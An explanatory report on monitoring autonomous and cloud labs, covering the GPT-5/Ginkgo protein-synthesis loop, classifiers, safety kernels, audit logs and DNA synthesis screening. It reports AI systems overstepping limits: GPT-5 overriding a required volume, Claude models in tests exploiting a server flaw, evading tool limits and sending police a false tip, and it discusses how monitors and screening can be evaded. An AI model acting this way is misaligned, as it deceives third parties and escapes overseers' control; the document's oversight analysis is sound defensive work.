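# Monitoring what an autonomous lab physically makes and what its model says

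## The autonomous lab and the points where it can be watched

An autonomous lab, which researchers also call a self-driving lab, is a laboratory in which software chooses the experiments, robots run them and the results feed the next choice. Such labs work on drugs, enzymes, catalysts and new materials. In some of them, a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, now designs the experiments in place of a scientist. The same equipment could in principle make something harmful, by accident or on purpose, so the people responsible for it need ways to supervise it. Output monitoring means checking the model's written answers, reasoning, tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and experiment instructions. Artifact monitoring means checking the physical materials ordered, the materials used and the products made.

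The idea of an autonomous lab is older than language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to two robots called Adam and Eve. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran them and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Eve searched for drug candidates and used each batch of results to choose what to test next. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, require an autonomous lab to complete at least one full cycle of the scientific method without a person steering it, so a pipetting robot that only works through a human's list does not qualify.

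A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers, who send their instructions over the internet. Some cloud labs are also autonomous labs, but a human scientist can use a cloud lab without AI, and a drug company can keep an autonomous lab for its own use. When an AI model directs the experiments in a cloud lab, one organisation may run the model while another runs the robots. Tobias and Wahab describe one such arrangement, SAMPLE, in which software at an academic laboratory designed enzymes and sent commands to robots at Strateos, a cloud lab company. This split affects oversight because the people who run the model can read its reasoning but never see the physical samples, while the lab operator handles the samples but may receive only a file of instructions.

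### Once round the loop

The running example is an experiment that OpenAI and the Boston biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how they connected GPT-5, a language model released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's cloud lab. The task was to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of inside living ones. A reaction needs a DNA template for the protein, the cell extract, and a long list of salts, buffers and energy sources. The test protein was a harmless one that glows green.

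Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the steps in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 first designed recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, with reference samples and controls in the remaining wells. The model wrote each plate's design as a structured data file, which custom code turned into a run for Catalyst, the software that controls Ginkgo's robots. Ginkgo's staff prepared and loaded the materials. Robotic arms and a transport track then carried the plates between instruments, which dispensed the liquids and kept the reactions warm, usually for 20 hours. A plate reader measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into a protein concentration. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote a laboratory notebook entry about them and designed the next batch.

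The companies ran this loop six times in six months. OpenAI reports a total of more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. Smith, Wong and colleagues give the same total, but count 480 plates and 29,527 recipes for the six rounds. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous best of $698, and the yield per litre rose by 27%. The result covers one protein in one reaction system. Some of the gain came from people, who improved the DNA template and the cell extract halfway through and gave the model internet access and a paper describing the previous record.

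The paper describes human involvement as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. That fairly describes an ordinary day in the lab, but Ginkgo's staff did more over the course of the project. They deliberately wrote every robot protocol themselves, so that GPT-5 could only fill in recipes within fixed limits. They also made the cell extract and built the DNA template. When supposedly identical wells gave widely different readings in the first round, they tested the stock solutions by hand and reformulated several of them.

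GPT-5 also suggested ingredients the lab did not stock. The staff had the model rank its suggestions, bought those that were commercially available, and added them to the list it could use in later rounds. The model selected experiments from the search space, which is the set of all permitted experiments, but people controlled that space and decided whether to buy the ingredients it suggested.

### What the pre-run validation tested

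Before each plate ran, software compared its design with a schema, a formal description of a valid plate. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments*, reports that the check covered plate layout, standards, controls, replication, reagent availability and volume limits. OpenAI says the check was meant to prevent "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but which no robot can carry out. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed.

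All of these tests check whether a design is properly specified and executable, not whether it is safe. A design for something dangerous would pass if it had proper controls and enough replicates, used only stocked reagents and respected every volume limit. This gap mattered little in this experiment, because a fixed reagent list and a single harmless DNA template left the model hardly any room to do damage. It would matter much more in a lab where the model or a customer chooses the DNA. OpenAI writes that it assesses the biosecurity implications of such work under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. That assessment covers the model and its safeguards in general, and the published validation contains no equivalent test for each plate.

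The validation let through two plates that it should have rejected. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells held more liquid than the specification allowed. In the other, the model made a unit conversion error in its code, so every well received only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and produced no protein. The team discovered both flaws after the plates had run. Someone who read only the scientific rationale for the second plate would have had no reason to suspect an arithmetic error in the code, but the finished wells made it obvious that something had gone wrong.

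In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model, told to act as a senior scientist, criticise and score each design and its justification. Both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good recipes, and costs kept falling in two later rounds that used no scoring. The scores measured scientific merit, so they do not show how well a reader would spot danger. But these results suggest some caution about predicting what a plate will do from how well its rationale reads.

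### Five places to look

An overseer can observe this loop at five points.

| Point on the loop | What there is to inspect | In the GPT-5 experiment | Kind of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text | Reasoning, answers, notes | Notebook entries and design rationales | Output |
| The instruction file | Which liquids go where, and how much | The plate file and the robot run made from it | Output, on the border with artifact |
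| The materials order | DNA and chemicals, and who wants them | Reagents that GPT-5 suggested and staff bought | Artifact |
| The product | What is in the well at the end | The glow of each well | Artifact |
| The shipment | What leaves the building, and for whom | Only data went back to the model | Artifact |

The instruction file is both something a model writes and a specification of physical events. As text, it belongs with the model's reasoning and notes, but an overseer can also compare it with the stockroom inventory beforehand and with the instruments' logs afterwards, which nobody can do with a paragraph of rationale. It is also the natural handover point between organisations. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the plate file as the interface between the model, which handled intent and design, and the lab, which handled everything physical. The robots ran a translation of GPT-5's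 file rather than the file itself, so anyone who approves the file is also trusting the code that translates it.

Buntz describes the notebook entries as an audit trail for the model's reasoning. They are convenient to read but need care because they are the model's own account of its work. The glow of a well is independent evidence, but it shows only how much of the expected green protein is present and would reveal little about an unexpected product that did not glow.

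Not every lab has all five points. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its cloud lab to the public in March 2026, with remote access to more than 70 instruments. At launch, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*, the service accepted no samples from customers and shipped no materials back. Customers sent in a design, and the lab built the DNA, ran the tests and returned data. This closes an obvious route for dangerous material to leave the building, and there are no shipments to check. But for some kinds of misuse, the data would be the valuable part. Other cloud labs do handle customers' materials. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on interviews and one company's website, that cloud labs routinely accept samples and will return products on request.

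Smith, Hanke and colleagues, a group led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, propose basing a lab's checks on its "latent capability", meaning what it could make if somebody took complete control of it. Existing American rules are mostly based on what a lab knowingly handles. Under the proposal, a lab that can't work with organisms or genetic material would need no special checks. A lab that could produce a pathogen would have to verify its customers, screen experiment protocols and examine incoming materials. The riskiest of these labs would also have to examine outgoing materials.

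### Misses and false alarms

A check at any of these points has a miss rate, the share of dangerous items it passes, and a false alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Making the check stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate.

Because dangerous items are presumably very rare, even a good check produces mostly false alarms. Write *p* for the share of items that are dangerous, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of flagged items that really are dangerous is then

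p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 designs, 10 are dangerous, and a check misses 10% of the dangerous designs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The check catches nine dangerous designs and passes one. It also flags about 1,000 harmless designs, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged designs is dangerous. Someone has to review every flagged design, and that work will soon become a burden for a lab meant to save human labour.

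In the GPT-5 experiment, two of the 480 executed plates, or about 0.4%, turned out to be flawed. This is not the validation's miss rate, which is the share of all flawed designs that it failed to reject. The paper does not give the total number of flawed designs, so the miss rate can't be calculated. If the software passed two flawed designs, its miss rate would be 2% if it had rejected 98 others, but 50% if it had rejected only two. These flaws were also scientific errors, so neither rate would measure how well the software catches dangerous designs.

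### How large the risk is

People who study the subject disagree about how much of this checking cloud labs need today. In April 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a survey of 15 cloud lab organisations in five countries and an analysis of how people seeking chemical or biological weapons might exploit such labs. Smith, Hanke and colleagues call it the most detailed public map of the field. A 2025 paper from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats cloud labs as a new kind of business that export controls fit badly. A common worry in this work is that dangerous experiments will require less skill. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for the field, warns that capable models combined with remotely accessible labs make sophisticated experiments easier for non-experts. *Without Safeguards, AI-Biology Integration Risks Creating Future Pandemics*,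 a 2025 position paper, goes further, arguing that AI combined with automated biology could help even users without deep expertise enhance dangerous traits in pathogens.

Sceptics answer that there are very few biology cloud labs. Most of the 15 organisations appear to run platforms for their own use, and only a handful sell access to outsiders. Tobias and Wahab note that Strateos, which ran the SAMPLE robots, has since closed its public subscription service. Getting a new protocol to work has usually taken weeks of consultation with the operator's staff, who would ask what it was for. Automation is also worthwhile mainly when a customer wants the same procedure many times. Contract research organisations, where human technicians run experiments for hire, are better suited to unusual, small-scale work, and some sceptics consider them the greater concern.

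Part of that answer is becoming outdated. By July 2026, Ginkgo Cloud Lab listed fourteen protocols, up from the three LabCritics counted at launch. Most had a price and a delivery time, and AI agents could place orders too. Customers can now sometimes buy an experiment without a long client relationship. But the protocols mainly cover routine protein work, so the service is still some way from running any experiment a customer might want.

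Smith, Hanke and colleagues interviewed 21 people in late 2025, and the interviews mostly support the sceptics' view of current labs. Most of the lab operators and biosecurity experts did not believe that today's automated labs could produce pathogens without extensive effort by workers on site. The researchers add that older routes, such as university laboratories, may present fewer barriers for now. They also find limited reassurance in the sector's small size, since one highly capable facility could be enough for deliberate misuse.

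*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, attributes much of the disagreement to people confusing giving information with carrying out experiments. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but the reader has to perform it. An AI agent connected to robots can perform parts of it. The paper judges such agents increasingly good at planning and running structured workflows, but still poor at hands-on manipulation, interpreting ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore give the most help to people who already have a well-organised lab to connect them to, and the paper ranks well-funded non-state groups, along with some attacks on agriculture, above the lone amateur with a chatbot. The GPT-5 experiment fits this assessment fairly well, since the model handled tens of thousands of recipes but people fixed the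 problems with the liquids.

It is much less certain how long that division of labour will last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, says the barrier between digital advice and physical capability could fall as closed-loop labs mature, and reports signs that this has begun. Nobody has formally tested what commercial automated labs could be made to produce. Smith, Hanke and colleagues want such tests, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous organisms. Until those tests are done, the low estimates rest mainly on the opinion of people who know the machines.

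## Monitoring what the model says and instructs

Output monitoring begins with the user's request and ends just before a robot moves. A developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on the conversation, and review the model's reasoning and tool calls. The lab operator can then check the experiment file. In a cloud lab, the developer usually controls the first three checks and the operator controls the last, so neither may know how well the other's checks work.

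### Refusals and classifiers

The developer has trained the model itself to refuse certain requests. The model reads the conversation, including any documents or results in it, and declines in its reply. If it won't design the experiment, no file reaches the lab.

A classifier is a program, separate from the model, that labels text as acceptable or unacceptable. It can read the user's prompt before the model answers, or the answer as the model produces it, and block either one. Because it is separate, it can still catch an answer that a user has tricked the model into giving.

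A recent test of OpenAI's flagship model shows why developers use both classifiers and the model's own refusals. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a benchmark that asked for help evading biosecurity screening, an early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused when tested in the same way. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, which suggests that the classifiers had been masking a weakness in the model that customers using the finished product would never have noticed.

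Researchers inside an AI company may work without some of these protections. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cybersecurity tests normally run without the cyber safeguards on released models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes different protections for each stage: isolated computing environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and defences against misuse when the public does. So we can infer little from a public chatbot's safeguards about those in an autonomous lab that a developer's own scientists run with an unreleased model.

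Developers have also tried to keep the filters narrow. When Anthropic announced stricter weapons safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said they should cause refusals only on "a very narrow set of topics" (quoted by thezvi in *Claude 4 You*). Narrow filters spare most biologists from false alarms, but they also leave most ordinary laboratory work outside the filter.

### Reasoning and tool calls

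Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an agent also issues tool calls, such as a search, an order or a command to run a plate. A person or another model can review both. The reasoning may reveal what the model is trying to achieve, and the tool call specifies its next action. To stop that action rather than just report it, a monitor has to read the call before it runs.

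Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built it for computer security, but a lab could use the same kind of check on a model's instructions before they reach its ordering system or robots. Such checks will matter more as models do more of the lab work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an outside test that used harmless stand-in organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone.

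Reviewing transcripts afterwards can cover hundreds of millions of them, but it may find an incident months late. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That scan missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. No human team could read that many transcripts, but a Claude reviewer may share some blind spots with the Claude models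 it checks.

Written reasoning helps a monitor only if it reflects what the model is going to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a long chapter on this, under the name "monitorability". The chapter covers both ordinary and adversarial conditions, including how far the model can control its written reasoning and whether it can evade a monitor.

### Limits that software can check

The last chance to stop an experiment while it is still only a design comes when the lab receives the file. In the GPT-5 experiment, the software checked whether a design was complete and executable, but a well-formed command can still be dangerous to carry out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework that researchers at several Chinese universities and institutes published in February, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". It proposes a small, trusted program called a safety kernel, which sits between the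 model and the instruments and approves or blocks each action.

The kernel enforces an operating boundary, an idea that the framework borrows from self-driving cars. Let *x* stand for the state of the lab: its temperatures, pressures, robot positions, stocks of material and progress through the procedure. Engineers write each rule as a function cᵢ(x), and the lab is within its boundary when

cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every rule i.

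For a reactor that must stay at or below 80 °C, the rule is T − 80 ≤ 0. Other rules can keep incompatible chemicals apart, keep a robot arm out of certain spaces or fix the order of steps.

Each action then goes through six steps:

1. The model requests a change, and the software logs the request with the reasoning behind it.
2. The software reserves the equipment and reads the sensors.
3. A simulation runs the whole action, because a reaction can start and finish at a safe temperature but overheat in between.
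4. The kernel tests the simulated run against the rules.
5. If the run passes, the instruments carry out the action while sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
6. The software confirms that the lab has reached the intended state.

A failure at the testing or execution stage stops the action and goes into the log.

During the run, a control barrier function supplies a second limit. This is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, the controller allows only actions that satisfy

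dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. For the reactor, h = 80 − T, so the condition becomes dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may warm by 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, but only by 0.2 °C a minute at 78 °C. The permitted rate falls to zero as the temperature reaches the limit. If the model asks for faster heating, the controller picks the permitted action closest to the request. If the request is already safe, it goes through unchanged.

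This guarantee holds only if the equations describe the equipment accurately, the sensors work, and the controls are strong enough to keep the system safe. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the controller may have no safe action available.

There is little evidence that the whole framework works. *Safe-SDL* describes one intervention in detail. A model proposed adding all of a catalyst at once, and the simulation predicted a temperature spike to about 300 °C, beyond what the reactor could handle. The kernel rejected the command, the model proposed adding the catalyst slowly, and the reaction stayed within its limits. *Safe-SDL* defines measures such as the false alarm rate and the time taken to intervene, but gives no values for them and leaves results from deployment to later versions. It also notes that language models perform poorly on LabSafety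 Bench, a test of whether they recognise laboratory hazards. Their poor results are a good reason not to rely on the model's own judgement, but they don't show how many dangerous commands a kernel would catch.

Most of these rules are about accidents, so they do less to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone could make a poison without overheating a reactor or crashing a robot arm. The framework also proposes lists of permitted materials and blocks on legally restricted compounds, which would still apply if someone tricked the model. These would help as long as the dangerous item is on the right list and the bottle contains what its label says.

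Google researchers have tried a similar check on real robots. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, which maintains a digital twin, a software copy of the lab that tracks the position and contents of every plate, well and pipette tip. Each block of commands must pass a simulated run on the copy before the robots receive it. In one test, a model tried to lower eight pipette tips at once into a trough 71.2 mm long. The tips spanned at least 72.0 mm, so the simulator rejected the move and the model switched to seven tips.

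The same experiment had a fault that the simulator did not predict. After a mixing step, a film of concentrated dye stayed inside the tips and washed into the next wells, adding about 41% more dye than specified. The model traced the cause by measuring the wells and then changing which tips did the mixing. All of these tests used dyed water, so they show how well the software models liquid movement but don't test whether it can recognise a dangerous experiment. Delley and colleagues present automatic referral of DNA and RNA synthesis to a biosecurity check as an extension of the system.

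### Keeping a log of what the lab did

If a check fails to stop something, investigators need a record of what happened. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a design for such a record. Some of the institutions involved also worked on *Safe-SDL*, and the proposal uses that name for its own safety gate.

The log has a separate entry for each stage of an action: the model's proposal, the gate's decision, the command to the instrument, the instrument's acknowledgement, completion, and any corrective step. Each entry records the experiment, the type of instrument, the operation, its parameters and its outcome. It also links to the events that led to it and has two timestamps, one from the control software and one from the device, because their clocks may disagree. Linked records hold the sensor readings, the raw data exchanged with the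 instrument, the version of the safety rule and any human override. An investigator could then tell whether the model proposed something wrong, the gate blocked it or an instrument broke down. The software must log the proposal and the decision before sending a new command.

The gate first checks units, permitted ranges and available equipment. It then keeps monitoring throughout the run, including the long waits while something heats or cools. The example in the proposal tracks temperature *T*, the force *F* of a robot's contact and the distance *d* between the robot and protected glassware. The safety margin is the smallest of three scaled distances from a limit:

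m = min{(T_max − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_min)/s_d}.

The constants s_T, s_F and s_d put degrees, newtons and millimetres on a common scale. The gate blocks further action if the margin falls too low. It also does so if a sensor reading is out of date, because a thermometer that has stopped updating can make a reaction look stable when it isn't. Zhang and colleagues say that chemical and biological hazards outside the written rules need separate controls and human approval.

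So far the group has built the control software and a basic log. It has not yet tested whether investigators can reconstruct a full run from the log, and it has no safety statistics. For future tests, Zhang and colleagues want labs to introduce faults deliberately and report how many the gate catches, how often it blocks normal actions and how quickly it reaches a safe state. They are right that an accident-free record means little if no hazard has ever reached the gate. Someone with administrator rights could also alter the basic log, so it would need tamper-evident storage to be useful for security.

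### Whether content filters suit biology

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that reading outputs for dangerous content is the wrong starting point for AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. A filter can only block a dangerous design if it recognises the danger. Users can get round keyword filters, and software that compares designs with known pathogens will miss new dangerous designs that do not resemble them. The remaining option is to predict what a sequence would do, but databases of biological functions are incomplete, and no current method reliably predicts whether a new sequence would be toxic or cause disease. If developers compensate with very strict filters, they block a lot of legitimate research.

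Feldman and colleagues therefore want developers to check the user as well as the output, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. A university or company would vouch for its researchers, and the developer would decide which institutions to trust. Software would still screen the outputs, and a third check would flag behaviour over time that doesn't fit the user's stated research. People would review any flags before a user lost access.

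The point about prediction is strong, but it does not justify dropping content filters, which the proposal keeps as its second layer. Feldman and colleagues call the screening tools imperfect but useful when a reviewer knows the context. Their argument does rule out treating a clean filter result as proof that a design is safe.

The proposal's case for checking users also has a weakness. It assumes that most people need an institution to make practical use of a biological design, because somebody has to test it in a lab. Cloud labs that sell experiments to outsiders make that less true, unless they check their customers too. An institution can also vouch for someone who later turns out to be dangerous, which is why the proposal includes monitoring users after they are admitted.

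The main defence of filters is that they stop less skilled users. A beginner has to ask for explanations in ordinary language, and a classifier can recognise a request for help with evading a safety check without predicting what any protein does. SecureBio's results support this, since every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards refused such requests. The results don't show that a persistent user would fail after rewording the question many times, which OpenAI tests separately. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists evaluations of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, over single messages and longer conversations.

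Refusal rates also don't measure how many people give up after a refusal. An expert who already understands the dangerous part of a project can ask only for help with routine steps, and those requests look like everyone else's. Filters probably help most against amateurs and much less against well-funded groups, which the ICML position paper on AI scientist agents describes as the greater concern.

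OpenAI already combines the two approaches. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-science model, lists "trust-based access" alongside biological and chemical safeguards. In May, the company had expanded access to an earlier Rosalind model for vetted developers and US government partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

### Where reading the text helps and where it fails

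The main advantage of output monitoring is that it can stop an experiment before the lab makes anything that would need to be contained or destroyed. Software can also read a design or simulate a run without using reagents or instrument time, so a lab can check every experiment instead of only some of them.

Text can also reveal a user's purpose, which is usually impossible to tell from the contents of a test tube. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a vaccine researcher whose designs resemble influenza proteins. A filter would flag the designs, but a reviewer would see that they fit the project. The same designs from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would deserve a closer look.

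But a text description of an experiment can be wrong. The VERID instructions gave the intended amount of dye, while the wells held considerably more. In another VERID test, the model was supposed to halve the concentration at each step, but for most dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The model's explanation was poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and found that dense dye was collecting at the bottom of the wells and that some tips were pressing against the plastic. A reader who had only the model's explanation would have missed part of the cause. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* adds that fluent writing makes unsupported claims harder to detect.

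A harmful instruction may also look technically ordinary. A command to move a small volume from one well to another and keep it warm looks the same whatever the liquid is. To judge whether the command is harmful, the lab needs to know what is in the first well, but the instruction file may contain only a label.

The developer's monitors cover only the models it runs. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without the developer's classifiers or transcript reviews, and they can retrain it to refuse less. A cloud lab can still check the files it receives, whichever model wrote them. If the same person controls the model and the lab, every check in this section is optional unless an outside rule requires it.

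### The false police tip

A case from outside the laboratory shows that supervision can be far from effective even when a model's text is readable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

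In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website contained no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

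The model sent the tip on July 18. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police hadn't known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and had never gone to investigators.

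No robot moved and nobody made any material in this case, so we can't use it to estimate how often an autonomous lab would do something similar. But Anthropic did not alert the police for more than two months, even though the tip was in plain English and appeared in a test the company was running itself. The list of prohibited actions also had a gap that looks obvious only in hindsight, and people writing a lab's safety rules could easily leave a similar one.

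Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", meaning Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. GPT-5's override of a required buffer volume looks a little similar, though nothing published suggests a common cause. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch these actions.

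## How orders for synthetic DNA are screened

An experiment file may identify a liquid only by its label, but an overseer can check DNA earlier, when somebody orders it. Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds to match a sequence written on a computer. Laboratories buy it from commercial suppliers for work on vaccines, diagnostics, medicines, crops and industrial biotechnology, according to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit partnership, reports in *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) that short pieces can arrive within 24 hours and gene-length ones in about a week.

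An AI model can write any DNA sequence, but robots can't use it until a supplier, or a benchtop synthesizer in the user's own lab, makes the DNA. Screening at this point works whichever model wrote the sequence, even if the user has got round that model's safeguards. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls synthetic DNA a "chokepoint" because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen depends on it and only a few suppliers make complex genes. Screening doesn't catch poisons made without DNA or organisms a lab already has.

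Synthesis screening means checking an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before the supplier makes or ships the order. Private companies developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, after researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Screening has been largely voluntary since then, though a new American policy covers federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* discusses who falls outside it.

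### One harmless order

Suppose a university lab orders the gene for a routine metabolic enzyme from a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Suppliers differ in the details of how they check customers, but *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025) sets out the checks that EBRC recommended to the US government.

The supplier first confirms the customer's email address or phone number and checks their name, institution and country against lists of parties it may not sell to. It also asks the customer whether the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Customers who say yes can avoid a later delay by sending evidence of a legitimate purpose with the order.

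The sequence arrives as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Software compares it with a reference collection of sequences of concern. Many tools also translate it into the protein it would produce, since different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. The enzyme gene resembles one found in disease-causing relatives of the lab strain, so the software looks for a closer match to something harmless. It finds exactly the same gene in the harmless lab strain. It may also identify the gene as one that many kinds of bacteria need to survive. Either finding would normally clear the order.

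If the screening software flags an order, a person reviews it. The reviewer checks what the flagged stretch of DNA does and whether the customer has a plausible reason to want it. Publications, patents and the university's website may answer both questions without anyone contacting the customer. If they don't, the reviewer can ask for a research plan, a grant number, the name of a biosafety officer or proof that the university approved the work. For example, a reviewer who finds that the flagged stretch is an ordinary metabolic gene and that the customer's research group studies metabolism would release the order.

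A supplier that can't establish a legitimate purpose should refuse the order. Under EBRC's proposal, it should also contact the FBI if its concerns remain and it has reason to think the customer may break the law, even inadvertently. Mackelprang notes that suppliers currently have very different ideas about which orders to report.

Cloud labs complicate the customer check because the buyer and the eventual user may be different people. The same proposal would require evidence about the end user, or proof that an intermediary such as a distributor has its own process for checking. A cloud lab that buys DNA for a remote client acts much like a distributor. The supplier sees a reputable company with a real laboratory address and, unless it asks about the client, relies on the lab to know who that client is. If the lab makes the DNA itself, as Ginkgo's cloud lab does, it has to screen both the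 sequence and the customer. When an AI agent places the order, the reviewer also needs to know which person or institution is responsible for the agent.

### Three ways to compare sequences

The oldest method is similarity search. The software aligns the ordered sequence with those in a database, scores how closely they match, and flags the order if the closest match comes from an organism on a control list. This needs little more than public databases and a list, but *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) warns that many sequences in those databases have inaccurate or ambiguous labels. Dangerous organisms also have harmless relatives with very similar genes, so a person often has to decide unclear cases.

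A statistical family model describes a whole group of related sequences instead of a single example. For each position in a protein, it records how often each amino acid (a building block of proteins) occurs in the family. In a simplified version, the score of a sequence x is

S = Σᵢ log₂[pᵢ(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)],

where pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of the amino acid at position i within the family, and q(xᵢ) is its frequency in proteins generally. An amino acid that occurs at that position in 80% of the family but makes up only 5% of proteins generally adds 4 to the score. One that occurs there in only 1.25% of the family, with the same 5% background, subtracts 2. A high total means that the sequence probably belongs to the family, even if nobody has seen that exact version before.

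The Common Mechanism, a free tool maintained by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva, combines these two methods. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages. Statistical models first look for known toxins and genes involved in disease. A similarity search then finds the closest known organism and checks whether it is on an international control list. If the organism is listed and is not a virus, the third stage looks for evidence that the gene is benign, such as a role in basic cell processes. The tool flags matches to listed toxins and viruses, and to disease-related genes from other listed pathogens. A small share of sequences come from listed pathogens but have no known function, and the supplier decides whether to investigate them.

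Many suppliers have promised customers not to share their sequences with anyone, but they can still use the Common Mechanism because it can run on their own computers. The code and initial databases are public, so governments can check that the tool isn't sending data abroad or flagging sequences for undisclosed reasons. Malicious users can also study them, but Wheeler and colleagues argue that the family models make evasion difficult and that outside testing will improve the tool, as it has improved open security software. They acknowledge that a list limited to well-established, regulated threats includes only a fraction of the sequences someone could misuse.

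SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, uses exact matching and keeps its list secret. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how the foundation builds the database. Let C be the set of short fragments from controlled sequences, V a set of predicted variants that might still work, and H the fragments that also occur in known harmless sequences. The database is

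D = (C ∪ V) \ H,

which means everything in C or V except what is also in H. The software divides an order into fragments in the same way and looks for any that appear in D. Since the foundation has already removed the known harmless fragments, an exact match needs much less interpretation than a similarity score.

The supplier needs to make this comparison without revealing its customer's design, and SecureDNA needs to make it without revealing D. Ordinary scrambling would not be enough, because someone could scramble every possible short fragment and look up the results. SecureDNA therefore adds a secret key k, which separate computers called keyservers hold. In simplified notation, the exchange works like this:

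1. The supplier converts a fragment w into a mathematical value M(w) and disguises it with a random number r, giving M(w)ʳ.
2. The keyservers apply the secret key and return M(w)ʳᵏ.
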